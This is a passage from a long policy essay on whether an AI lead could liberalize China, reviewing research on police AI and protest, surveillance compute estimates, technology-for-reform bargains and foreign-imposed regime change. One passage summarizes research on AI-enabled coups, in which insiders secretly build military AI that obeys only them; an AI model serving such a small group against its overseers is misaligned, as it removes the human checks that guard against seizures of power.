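It was harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunderstorms affects whether a local protest goes ahead. The researchers took 18 weather measures, used a statistical procedure to pick out the combinations that best predicted unrest, and then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

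They found that one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Weather that would normally bring four extra incidents would bring about three in a place with that much more AI. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect fell by about half, but cameras without AI made no clear difference.

Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so places with more police AI might have been calmer for some other reason, such as better local government. To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, and found it had no significant effect on unrest. But their main estimate is fairly imprecise, and in some versions it is only barely statistically significant.

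A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI reduces a government's need for officers on the street.

The companies also gained. A firm that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50%. Roughly half the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became more likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give a company access to huge amounts of data, which it can use to improve its other products. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which is evidence against the view that authoritarian rule will hold back Chinese AI. They don't claim that China's political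 stability rests mainly on AI.

### More arrests, less welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains why better information about his opponents might change how a dictator treats everyone else. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy people has to keep the mildly unhappy content with clinics, pensions and other public services, so that they won't join the determined opponents. Once he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

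Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase consisted mainly of population databases and ways to track people's identity documents. Counties that had it by 2005 later spent about 4 to 12% more on public security than they would have without it, depending on the estimation method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. The second phase added street cameras, and in the counties that piloted them, the number of political prisoners roughly doubled, though from a low base of about one new prisoner per county every eight years.

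By 2017 police in the pilot counties were no longer arresting more people than police in the other counties. Xu suggests that they may have already jailed most of the dissidents they could find, or that the rest had learned to hide. Surveillance might also lose the Party some goodwill in the long run, since people's satisfaction with the government tends to rise and fall with the quality of public services.

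### Language models in censorship and policing

Both studies use data from before large language models were widely used. These models can classify text by its meaning, while older software mostly matched keywords and faces. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to train a language model to flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt local police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the dataset.

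In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request shows that somebody wanted to build such a system, but not that the police have one.

Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and that security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition with biometric data and communications monitoring. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and has an interest in making Chinese AI sound dangerous, but many journalists and human rights researchers have independently documented the surveillance in Xinjiang.

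So far AI has made China's enforcers more productive, but the Party still needs a lot of them. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that AI now does much of China's online censorship, but that human reviewers still supply political judgement that the software lacks. An OpenAI report from February 2026 described a Chinese operation to harass critics abroad that used thousands of fake accounts and employed hundreds of people. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how China has merged digital surveillance with grassroots organisations. Local governments divide neighbourhoods into small grids and pay workers to watch each one. Chinese officials have said there are about 4.5 million of these workers.

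### How good does police AI have to be?

Absolute capability is what a system can do, and relative capability is how it compares with a rival's. Armies care about relative capability, because a good drone is little use against a much better one. Police trying to find the organisers of a strike in Chengdu need software that can do the job, and it doesn't matter to them whether an American model could do it faster.

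Most repression at home requires only AI that is capable enough for the task, even if other countries have better AI. This is a serious problem for the hope that a democratic lead will change China. Amodei comes close to making this point when he warns that even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves.

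The evidence so far fits the distinction. The first phase of the Golden Shield was mostly databases and was running years before modern AI existed. China also wasn't behind in facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues cite a ranking based on American government tests in which Chinese firms held the top four places for accuracy.

A state one or two years behind would therefore have nearly everything it needs for the repression it practises now. It might lack abilities that only future models will have, such as reliably identifying hidden dissenters from their ordinary conversations. But if American companies could build such a system in 2028, a two-year lead would mean that the Chinese police could have it in 2030, and the delay would matter only if a crisis came in between.

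Repression starts to depend on who has the better AI if somebody gives citizens better AI than the police have, or uses better AI to break into police systems from abroad. Dissidents might then be able to hide their messages, or outsiders could corrupt the lists of suspects. This is the best reason to think a lead could weaken repression, but democracies would have to use their lead against the Party's security forces.

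### Would a shortage of chips help?

Chip controls could also limit how much surveillance China can run, however good its models are. Rough arithmetic suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the police want to analyse.

If each of China's 1.1 billion internet users wrote 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, the total would be 2.2 trillion. A small language model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, could read that much each day on about 5,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips running at 30% of their rated speed. A government could easily find that many chips. In mid-2025, Chinese officials said the country's AI services were already processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day. WeChat, China's main messaging app, has no end-to-end encryption, so the company that runs it can read the messages.

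Analysing video would take much more computing power. China has more than 500 million surveillance cameras, by common industry estimates. If the same model processed one frame per second from each, at 250 tokens a frame, it would need about 26 million chips, far beyond what China can make. But the police don't need to run the model on every camera. They could use much simpler software to recognise faces and save the larger model for footage that matters. Running it on one camera in a thousand would take about 26,000 chips.

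These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, a shortage of chips would probably not prevent China from reading its citizens' messages, though it could rule out Amodei's more extreme possibilities, such as a powerful AI agent assigned to every person.

### What surveillance can't fix

Cameras did not prevent China's protests of November 2022. Identifying the protesters afterwards did not make the Covid policy any more workable, and the government had to drop it. A ruler can use surveillance to find out who is angry about a failing policy, but he still has to change the policy or accept the anger.

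People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they learn the actual risk of breaking them. According to a book excerpt published by the Council on Foreign Relations, rulers who use digital repression also have to consider public backlash and damage to their reputations.

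The ruler's information may also be worse than it looks. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data a government uses to train its AI, because frightened people write what is safe and a model trained on their posts gets worse at spotting real dissent. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn that AI could reinforce what autocrats already believe and make their mistakes harder for them to see. Both arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence yet that either problem has led a government to make a major error.

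Most dictators also have more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI could help a ruler watch his generals as well, but he would still depend on the people who run the surveillance system.

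That person could become a new danger to the ruler. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They suggest that insiders might, for example, secretly build military AI that obeys only them. This is also a forecast. If it's right, a dictator who uses software to replace thousands of people who might refuse his orders will be safer from his soldiers but more exposed to a few engineers and security chiefs.

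A coup of that kind would be unlikely to make China freer. The new rulers would take over the cameras, databases and models along with the government, and would have strong reasons to keep using them.

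## Can access to technology be traded for political reform?

A government that uses AI to control its people might give up some of that control for a large enough reward. Amodei's June 2026 coalition depends on this, since it would share chips only with countries that reject AI-powered repression. Governments have tried setting such conditions for communist and other authoritarian states since the 1970s.

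Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, revisit their earlier model of why former communist countries adopted European Union (EU) rules. In the model, a government complies when it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by reforming. In practice, the reward must be large, and the terms must be clear enough for both sides to tell whether the government has met them. The government must believe that it will get the reward if and only if it reforms, and the ruler must be able to survive the reform.

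Suppose a ruler values a trade deal at 100 and staying in power at 1,000. He thinks he has a 90% chance of getting the deal if he reforms and a 60% chance if he doesn't, because exporters on the other side want the trade anyway. Reforming then has an expected gain of only 30. Even a 5% risk that the reform will remove him from power is an expected loss of 50, which is enough to make him refuse.

### Trade for exit visas

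In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars. Most of those affected were Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States. The Soviet Union and the United States were then negotiating a trade agreement that would give Soviet exports most-favoured-nation (MFN) status, meaning the ordinary tariffs the United States charged most countries. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed making this status depend on whether the Soviet Union let people emigrate.

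Their amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974. A communist country could not get MFN status, American government credits or a trade agreement if it denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The president could waive these restrictions for a year at a time if he had assurances that emigration would become freer.

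Moscow made its clearest concession, ending the education tax, before the amendment became law. Pregelj says the government stopped collecting the tax in late 1972, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* cites a newspaper report from April 1973 in which Nixon told Jewish leaders that the tax had ended. Leonid Brezhnev discussed the amendment with the Politburo in a closed session in March 1973, according to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*. In October 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wrote to Jackson that he had Soviet assurances that emigration would rise above its 1973 level.

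Congress then capped government credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million, and in January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Pregelj says Moscow considered the amendment an intrusion into its domestic affairs. The encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* puts more weight on the cap, because Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. Both probably mattered, since Congress had made the reward much smaller and the concession more humiliating.

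The table gives the number of Jews and their relatives who left each year, in thousands. The figures up to 1982 combine emigration to Israel and to the United States, using data from Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. Most of the later figures come from news reports such as JTA's *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*.

| Year | Left | Year | Left | Year | Left |
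|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1978 | 28.9 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 1979 | 51.4 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1980 | 21.5 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1981 | 9.5 | 1989 | 71.2 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1982 | 2.7 | 1990 | 213.0 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1983 | 1.3 | 1991 | 179.7 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1984 | 0.9 | | |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1985 | 1.1 | | |

People still disagree about how the amendment affected these numbers. Its supporters credited it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews, as JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* reports. Nixon and Kissinger thought that public demands made Soviet leaders more stubborn and that quiet diplomacy would have got more people out.

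The emigration figures don't show whether the law worked. Emigration had already risen steeply when Jackson proposed the amendment in October 1972, and it fell by 41% in 1974, before the law passed. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had probably made Israel a less attractive destination. Emigration peaked in 1979, with the law in force, when Moscow wanted both an arms treaty and better trade terms. It collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Moscow had little left to gain from Washington.

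Many observers conclude that emigration simply followed relations between the two countries. This fits the 1980s well, but emigration rose between 1976 and 1979 while relations worsened. The much higher emigration after 1988 came with Gorbachev's wider liberalization, and the United States did not waive the restrictions until December 1990.

Romania accepted the deal that Moscow had refused. It received MFN status in 1975 and let enough people leave to keep it for more than a decade, but it remained one of the most repressive countries in Eastern Europe. Nicolae Ceaușescu could tolerate some emigration, which removed a few people who would otherwise have made trouble for him at home. But when Congress began to press him on human rights more broadly, he gave up the status in 1988.

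### The promises made at Helsinki

In August 1975, seven months after Jackson–Vanik became law, the Soviet Union made a different kind of bargain when it signed the Helsinki Final Act with the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe. Soviet leaders wanted the West to recognise Eastern Europe's post-1945 borders, and they got a promise that nobody would change those borders by force. In return, they promised to respect human rights and to let people and information move more freely between countries.

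The Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty and set no penalties. Moscow got what it wanted on the day it signed, so the West had nothing left to withhold. A ruler who believed he could ignore the human-rights clauses had every reason to accept them.

But Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act, and dissidents began to quote it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77 the following January. Western diplomats raised such cases at later conferences. The Soviet government arrested most of the Moscow group. In June 1978 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, briefed the Politburo on the coming trial of one member, Anatoly Shcharansky, according to a document in the Bukovsky Archive. The court sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years. The last members still free disbanded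 the group in 1982.

Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Helsinki Final Act contributed to the fall of communism. His argument is good for Czechoslovakia, where Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77, became president in December 1989. But in the Soviet Union, the police had defeated the Helsinki movement three years before Gorbachev took office. The act seems to have given Soviet dissidents arguments and foreign contacts that became useful mainly once Gorbachev stopped arresting people.

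Beijing is unlikely to consider such promises harmless. China signed the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but had still not ratified it more than 25 years later.

### Clinton's threat to China

China had held MFN status since 1980, but as a communist country it needed a new Jackson–Vanik waiver every year. After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, many members of Congress wanted to attach human-rights conditions to the waiver. Bill Clinton did so in May 1993 with *Executive Order 12850*, which gave China a year to comply.

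The order set two firm conditions: renewal had to promote free emigration, and China had to comply with an agreement on prison labour. It also called for "overall, significant progress" in five areas: beginning to adhere to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, releasing and accounting for political and religious prisoners, treating prisoners humanely, protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, and permitting foreign broadcasts. The order did not specify how many prisoners China had to free, or what would happen if China made progress in only two areas.

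When the year was up, Clinton said in *The President's News Conference* (1994) that China had not made significant overall progress. He renewed its trade status anyway and stopped tying it to human rights, though he kept the 1989 sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

Clinton pointed out that China had resolved the outstanding emigration cases, agreed on a procedure for prison labour disputes, released some well-known dissidents and provided information on Tibetan prisoners. Foreign Affairs' *How America Can Stop Getting Played by China* (2026) says Beijing made few meaningful improvements, if any. The two accounts differ mostly over how much small concessions matter. The Party made concessions it could safely make and kept arresting its critics.

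Clinton gave several reasons for dropping the link. American companies had sold China over $8 billion of goods the year before, which he said supported 150,000 jobs. He wanted China's help in keeping the Korean Peninsula free of nuclear weapons. No other country had joined the threat, so China could have bought from Europe or Japan instead. He also thought no great nation wants to appear to do the right thing only under foreign pressure. Wei (2015), in *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure*, gives much of the credit to supporters of trade, who persuaded Clinton that open trade would serve American security, business and human rights better than the threat.

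Chinese leaders could see this lobbying too. In March 1994 the police detained several dissidents shortly before Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, arrived in Beijing to discuss human rights. This suggests that the leaders did not expect the United States to carry out its threat. If China was almost certain to keep its trade status with or without reform, they would have gained almost nothing by reforming.

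### Joining the European Union

The EU had much better results with its neighbours. In 1993 it told the former communist countries that they could join once they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. The reward was access to a huge market, large subsidies, the right to work in other member states and a vote on EU decisions. Officials published regular reports on each candidate's progress. The EU could also say no without losing much, because the candidates needed it far more than it needed them.

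Slovakia is a test case for offering access in exchange for political reform. Its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, harassed opponents and the press, and in 1997 the EU left the country out of the first group to start membership talks. Mečiar did not change course, but Slovak voters removed him the next year. His successors carried out the reforms, and Slovakia joined the EU in 2004 with its neighbours.

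In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, Schimmelfennig (2005) argues that the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. Other countries, such as the Czech Republic, would probably have become democracies anyway. Even in Slovakia, the EU did not persuade an authoritarian leader to reform, but it gave voters another reason to replace him. They could do so because the country still had competitive elections.

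Turkey's bid to join the EU shows how much reform can depend on whether the promised reward is credible. After the EU accepted it as a candidate in 1999, Turkey abolished the death penalty, allowed some broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the army's role in politics. Membership talks opened in 2005. But the EU partly froze them the next year in a dispute over Cyprus, and the leaders of France and Germany said openly that they did not want Turkey as a full member. Reform slowed, and after a failed coup in 2016 the government jailed tens of thousands of people. By 2018 EU governments considered the talks at a standstill. Turkey's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, might have turned against reform anyway as he became more powerful, but by then he had little to lose with the EU by doing so.

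Once a country has joined the EU, the EU can no longer offer membership as a reward for reform. Viktor Orbán took power in Hungary in 2010, six years after it joined, and brought the courts, the media and the election rules increasingly under his party's control. The EU had no way to expel Hungary and was slow to withhold funds. In 2022 it withheld more than €20 billion. In December 2023 it released about €10 billion, a day before a summit at which it needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. It said Hungary had carried out judicial reforms, but the timing made its threat to withhold money less believable.

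In April 2026 Hungarian voters, like Slovak voters before them, replaced a government that would not reform. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán and won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Magyar had promised to fight corruption and recover the money the EU had frozen, so the EU's pressure may have helped him, though high prices and scandals also hurt Orbán.

In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested their model on EU members and newer candidates and found that credible incentives were crucial. China has no prospect of joining anything comparable to the EU, and it lacks the elections through which the EU's membership conditions had much of their effect.

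### What Atoms for Peace asked for

Amodei compares the entente strategy to Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953. The United States offered other countries research reactors, nuclear fuel and training. In return, recipients promised not to use this help for weapons and accepted inspections, which a new International Atomic Energy Agency later took over.

The programme did not require political reform. The United States gave nuclear help to Iran under the Shah, Spain under Franco and South Africa under apartheid. The political scientist Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies and build ties with their enemies' enemies. Democracies also used them to support other democracies, but these countries had already reformed.

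Even the promise about weapons was hard to enforce. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely both to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them, even when the help was apparently innocent, such as training scientists. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied Iran's Tehran research reactor when the Shah was in power. Fuhrmann wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that between 1988 and 1992, after the Shah's overthrow, Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor.

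Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors. Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics who replied in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, had argued elsewhere that the danger came from more sensitive help, such as equipment for enriching uranium. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb. Most countries that received civilian help never built a bomb, and the United States used its influence over South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes.

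So Atoms for Peace may have restrained some weapons programmes, but it is no precedent for liberalizing a government. Recent American sales of AI chips follow the same pattern. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to companies backed by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, up to about 35,000 for each company. It required security and reporting measures to keep the chips from unauthorized users, but not elections or a free press.

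### Offering AI to China

Access to foreign AI would be a large reward for China only if its own models fell much further behind. The lag today is short, so China can get most of the benefit by waiting.

The coalition could offer chips or access to models over the internet. Chinese companies most want chips, but chips would help China build its own models and close the gap, and the coalition couldn't take them back. Access to models is easier to cut off, which gives the coalition lasting leverage but would also make Beijing hesitate to let its hospitals and factories depend on it.

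The terms would also be harder to define than they were with the Soviet Union. American officials could count Soviet emigrants each month, but nobody has said what China would have to do to stop competing. It might have to close some data centres, accept a limit on the size of its models or give up its claim to Taiwan. A ban on using AI for repression would be even harder to check, because the police can use the same cameras and software to find a thief or a protester.

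Beijing also has reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of a deal. By 2005, as Pregelj records, the American government had found that Russia was fully complying with the emigration rules, but Jackson–Vanik still applied to it. Congress exempted Russia only in 2012, in the same law that imposed new human-rights sanctions on Russian officials.

American threats to withhold technology have also become less credible. CNAS's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* (2024) argues that weak responses to earlier Chinese provocations gave Beijing good reason to doubt threats of sanctions. In October 2025, according to Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration backed away from sweeping new export controls on software after China restricted rare earth exports. Two months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. A coalition would avoid Clinton's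 problem of acting alone, but each member would have companies that wanted to sell to China.

The Party's survival under the bargain would depend on which version of the offer it received. Amodei's 2024 terms would leave it in power, so it might accept them if it were far enough behind. But if the Party received American AI without reforming, it could use the technology to raise incomes and take the credit, which might strengthen its hold on power. Any liberalization would then have to come from something else, such as outside information.

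The June 2026 terms do include political reform, in the areas where the Party would find it most dangerous. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quiet pressure can sometimes free a particular prisoner, but the Party will not dismantle the system that keeps it in power. The gains from AI would be spread across the country, while the leaders would bear most of the risk. The Politburo could therefore consider an offer terrible even if the average Chinese citizen would find it generous.

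Some ruling parties have accepted that risk. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that the ruling parties in Taiwan and South Korea allowed free elections partly because they expected to win them. Taiwan's Kuomintang won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996 and held the presidency until 2000. If Slater and Wong are right, a ruling party is most likely to accept democratic reform when it is confident of its popularity. Isolating China until it gives in is meant to make the Communist Party less confident, which by their argument would make reform less likely.

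## What follows when outsiders remove a government?

If the Communist Party won't trade political control for technology, a democracy with a large AI lead might try to remove it from power. This is the most direct of the five channels, but it also gives the most reason to doubt premise 4, that what follows is more liberal.

### What usually replaces a fallen autocracy

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz followed 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as over only when there is a change in the written or unwritten rules about which group supplies the leaders, as there was when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979.

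Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. In the rest, the regime continued under a new leader. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than 23 of every 100 leadership changes led to democracy.

The odds that democracy follows the fall of an authoritarian regime have improved since the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, about two in three ruling-party regimes that fell gave way to democracy, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the Chinese Communist Party will fall. But much seems to depend on how a regime ends. Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the time when insiders changed the rules or the government lost an election, but less than one time in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion forced the regime out.

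Geddes and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't adjust for other differences between countries. A country with strong courts and a disciplined army may be more likely both to negotiate a transition and to become a democracy afterwards. Force may therefore do less harm to the chances of democracy than it appears to.

### Governments that foreigners overthrew

*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* summarizes Downes and Monten's study of cases in which one state removed another's government. They count a case when a foreign government forces out a country's effective leader and the country remains formally independent (Peceny 2014, *Article Review 26*). This includes cases where only the leader goes and the regime survives. They found 107 cases since 1816, and their full article, *Forced to Be Free?*, analyses the seventy from the twentieth century.

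On average, countries where outsiders removed the leader became little more democratic than similar countries where nobody intervened. Democracies that intervened did no better than autocracies, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

One objection is that interveners choose hard cases. Afghanistan was poor, divided and at war before 2001, so its failure to become a stable democracy might be weak evidence of the invasion's effect. Downes and Monten try to deal with this by matching, which means comparing each target with countries that were similar on the domestic conditions thought to affect democracy. This helps only with measured differences. If interveners tend to pick countries with unusually brutal security services, for example, matching can't correct for that unless the data record it.

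Interveners who tried to build democratic institutions, such as by sponsoring elections, did better than those who only replaced the leader. This difference is strong in the full data but only weakly significant in the matched data. Peceny thinks a broader set of cases might strengthen it. The study leaves out Bosnia, where foreign forces helped settle a civil war, and El Salvador, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalize without deposing its leader. It also leaves out failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, which would push the results the other way.

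El Salvador's government depended on American aid, so Washington could press it to reform without overthrowing it. China's government doesn't depend on the United States in this way.

### Why West Germany and Japan became democracies

Supporters of regime change often point to West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies under American occupation. Downes and Monten found that outsiders had more success establishing democracy in countries that were economically developed, had few ethnic divisions and had been democracies before. West Germany and Japan had all three advantages. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and Japan had party governments in the 1920s and gave all adult men the vote in 1925.

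Both countries also had capable states. In Japan, the Americans ruled through the existing ministries, whose officials knew how to collect taxes and distribute food. Both countries were totally defeated, so no rival government or army could claim to be fighting on. The occupation of Japan lasted until 1952, and the Western allies kept special powers in West Germany until 1955. Fear of the Soviet Union gave many Germans and Japanese another reason to cooperate.

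American forces quickly defeated Iraq's army in 2003, but many soldiers went home with their weapons. The occupation authority then dissolved the army and dismissed many officials who had belonged to Saddam Hussein's party. It handed over formal sovereignty after 14 months, and a war between Sunni and Shia groups followed. Ten years after the invasion, Downes and Monten judged Iraq barely more democratic than before.

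Afghanistan had a much weaker state, and the Taliban could regroup in Pakistan. American troops stayed for almost twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, so a long occupation isn't always enough to keep a new government in power.

According to Downes and Monten, the poor, weak states that outsiders can most easily overthrow are the least likely to become democracies afterwards. China is an extreme example of the opposite kind of state. It has two of the three domestic advantages, because it is fairly rich and over 90% Han, but it has almost no experience of democratic national government. However, nobody could occupy it as the United States occupied Japan, where about 350,000 American troops were stationed among 72 million people at the end of 1945. At that ratio, occupying China would take nearly seven million troops, about five times the American active-duty force.

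Armed drones might one day replace some of those soldiers. But a foreign army that used drones and AI surveillance to control 1.4 billion people would be doing much of what Amodei fears from autocracies.

### Civil war and weak successors

Even a successful overthrow can lead to civil war. Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023) found that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. There were about 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, according to a review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo. In an earlier essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reported that over 40% of affected countries had a civil war within ten years.

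That percentage alone means little because some of these countries would have had civil wars anyway, so Downes also compared targets with similar countries that weren't targeted, as he and Monten had done for democratization. The PRIO reviewer thinks he should have been more selective about which cases to include.

Downes gives two main explanations for the violence. If the old army scatters, its soldiers can start an insurgency, as happened in Iraq. The new leader also has to satisfy both the foreigners who installed him and the people he governs, and the two groups often want opposite things. He may face a revolt at home if he pleases the foreigners, or quarrel with them if he pleases his own people.

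The second problem also explains why interveners often don't get a friendly government. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them.

Replacing only the leader is the most common kind of imposed change and the one most likely to fail, according to a summary of Downes's book in Responsible Statecraft (2021), an American magazine that favours military restraint. But Goran Peic and Dan Reiter found in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power, and Civil War Onset* (2011) that civil war was more likely when outsiders changed a country's institutions as well as its leader, or defeated it in a war, because both weaken the state. An outsider may therefore have to accept a higher risk of civil war to give democracy a chance.

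### Covert operations

Nobody seriously proposes invading China, so the record of covert operations matters more here than the record of invasions. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) covers 64 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that helping foreign dissidents toppled the government in only about 10% of cases, while fomenting a coup worked more often. Nearly half of the leaders whom outsiders installed, openly or covertly, later lost power by force.

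The hard-cases objection still applies to these success rates. A spy agency can organise a coup only where some officers are willing to take part, so it probably tried coups against weaker governments and supported dissidents where it had no better option. The low success rate for dissidents may therefore partly reflect how strong the target governments were. China's government is stronger than nearly all of them, so this explanation gives little reason to expect an operation there to do better.

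The two best-known successes were Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In Iran, the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised a British oil company. The Shah then ruled as a dictator until the 1979 revolution. Downes and Monten count the overthrow as an imposed regime change, but Geddes and colleagues treat the monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979.

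In Guatemala, the CIA armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas and ran a radio station that made them sound like a large army. Many officers feared that American troops would come next, and they refused to fight for the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. Árbenz resigned in June 1954. Castillo Armas was murdered three years later. A civil war began in 1960, lasted 36 years and killed an estimated 200,000 people.

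Neither case tests whether covert action can democratize an autocracy, because both overthrown governments were more democratic than their replacements. Washington wanted anti-communist allies, and it got them for a while. An intervening government that wanted democracy might choose better partners, but they would still have to be capable of seizing power.

Outsiders can also use a milder method, interfering in elections. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin found that help from the United States or the Soviet Union raised a candidate's or party's vote share by about three percentage points on average. He adjusted for economic growth and earlier results, because great powers may choose races that are already close. Three points can decide a close election, but China has no national election to influence.

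The United States has also tried covert operations in China. Chinese forces captured and turned a team of CIA agents, then in November 1952 shot down a CIA plane that had come to collect one of them. The two CIA officers who survived, John Downey and Richard Fecteau, spent about two decades in prison. In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed or jailed 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

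### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In 2026 the United States helped remove the leaders of two hostile autocracies within two months. By early December neither country had become a democracy, and the groups that had ruled before were still in power.

On 3 January American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over two days later on the orders of the country's top court, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). ACLED's *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives* reports that the raid killed no Americans, and that Rodríguez began to improve relations with Washington and make reforms that suited it.

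Before the raid, Downes and O’Rourke warned that Maduro would be hard to remove and that chaos might follow. Removing him was easier than they expected, and the state did not collapse, largely because the United States left most of it in place. Three days after the capture, Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026) suggested that the operation might turn out to be more the removal of a leader than a full change of regime.

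Rodríguez has promised elections but set no date, and she says it would be irresponsible to hold them before rebuilding the economy. American officials want Venezuela to renew its top court and electoral authority first, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would give the country six months to call a vote. The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile in October and wants an election in 2027. On 3 December Rodríguez's brother Jorge, who leads the National Assembly, promised to accept the result of any constitutional election but also demanded an end to sanctions, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026).

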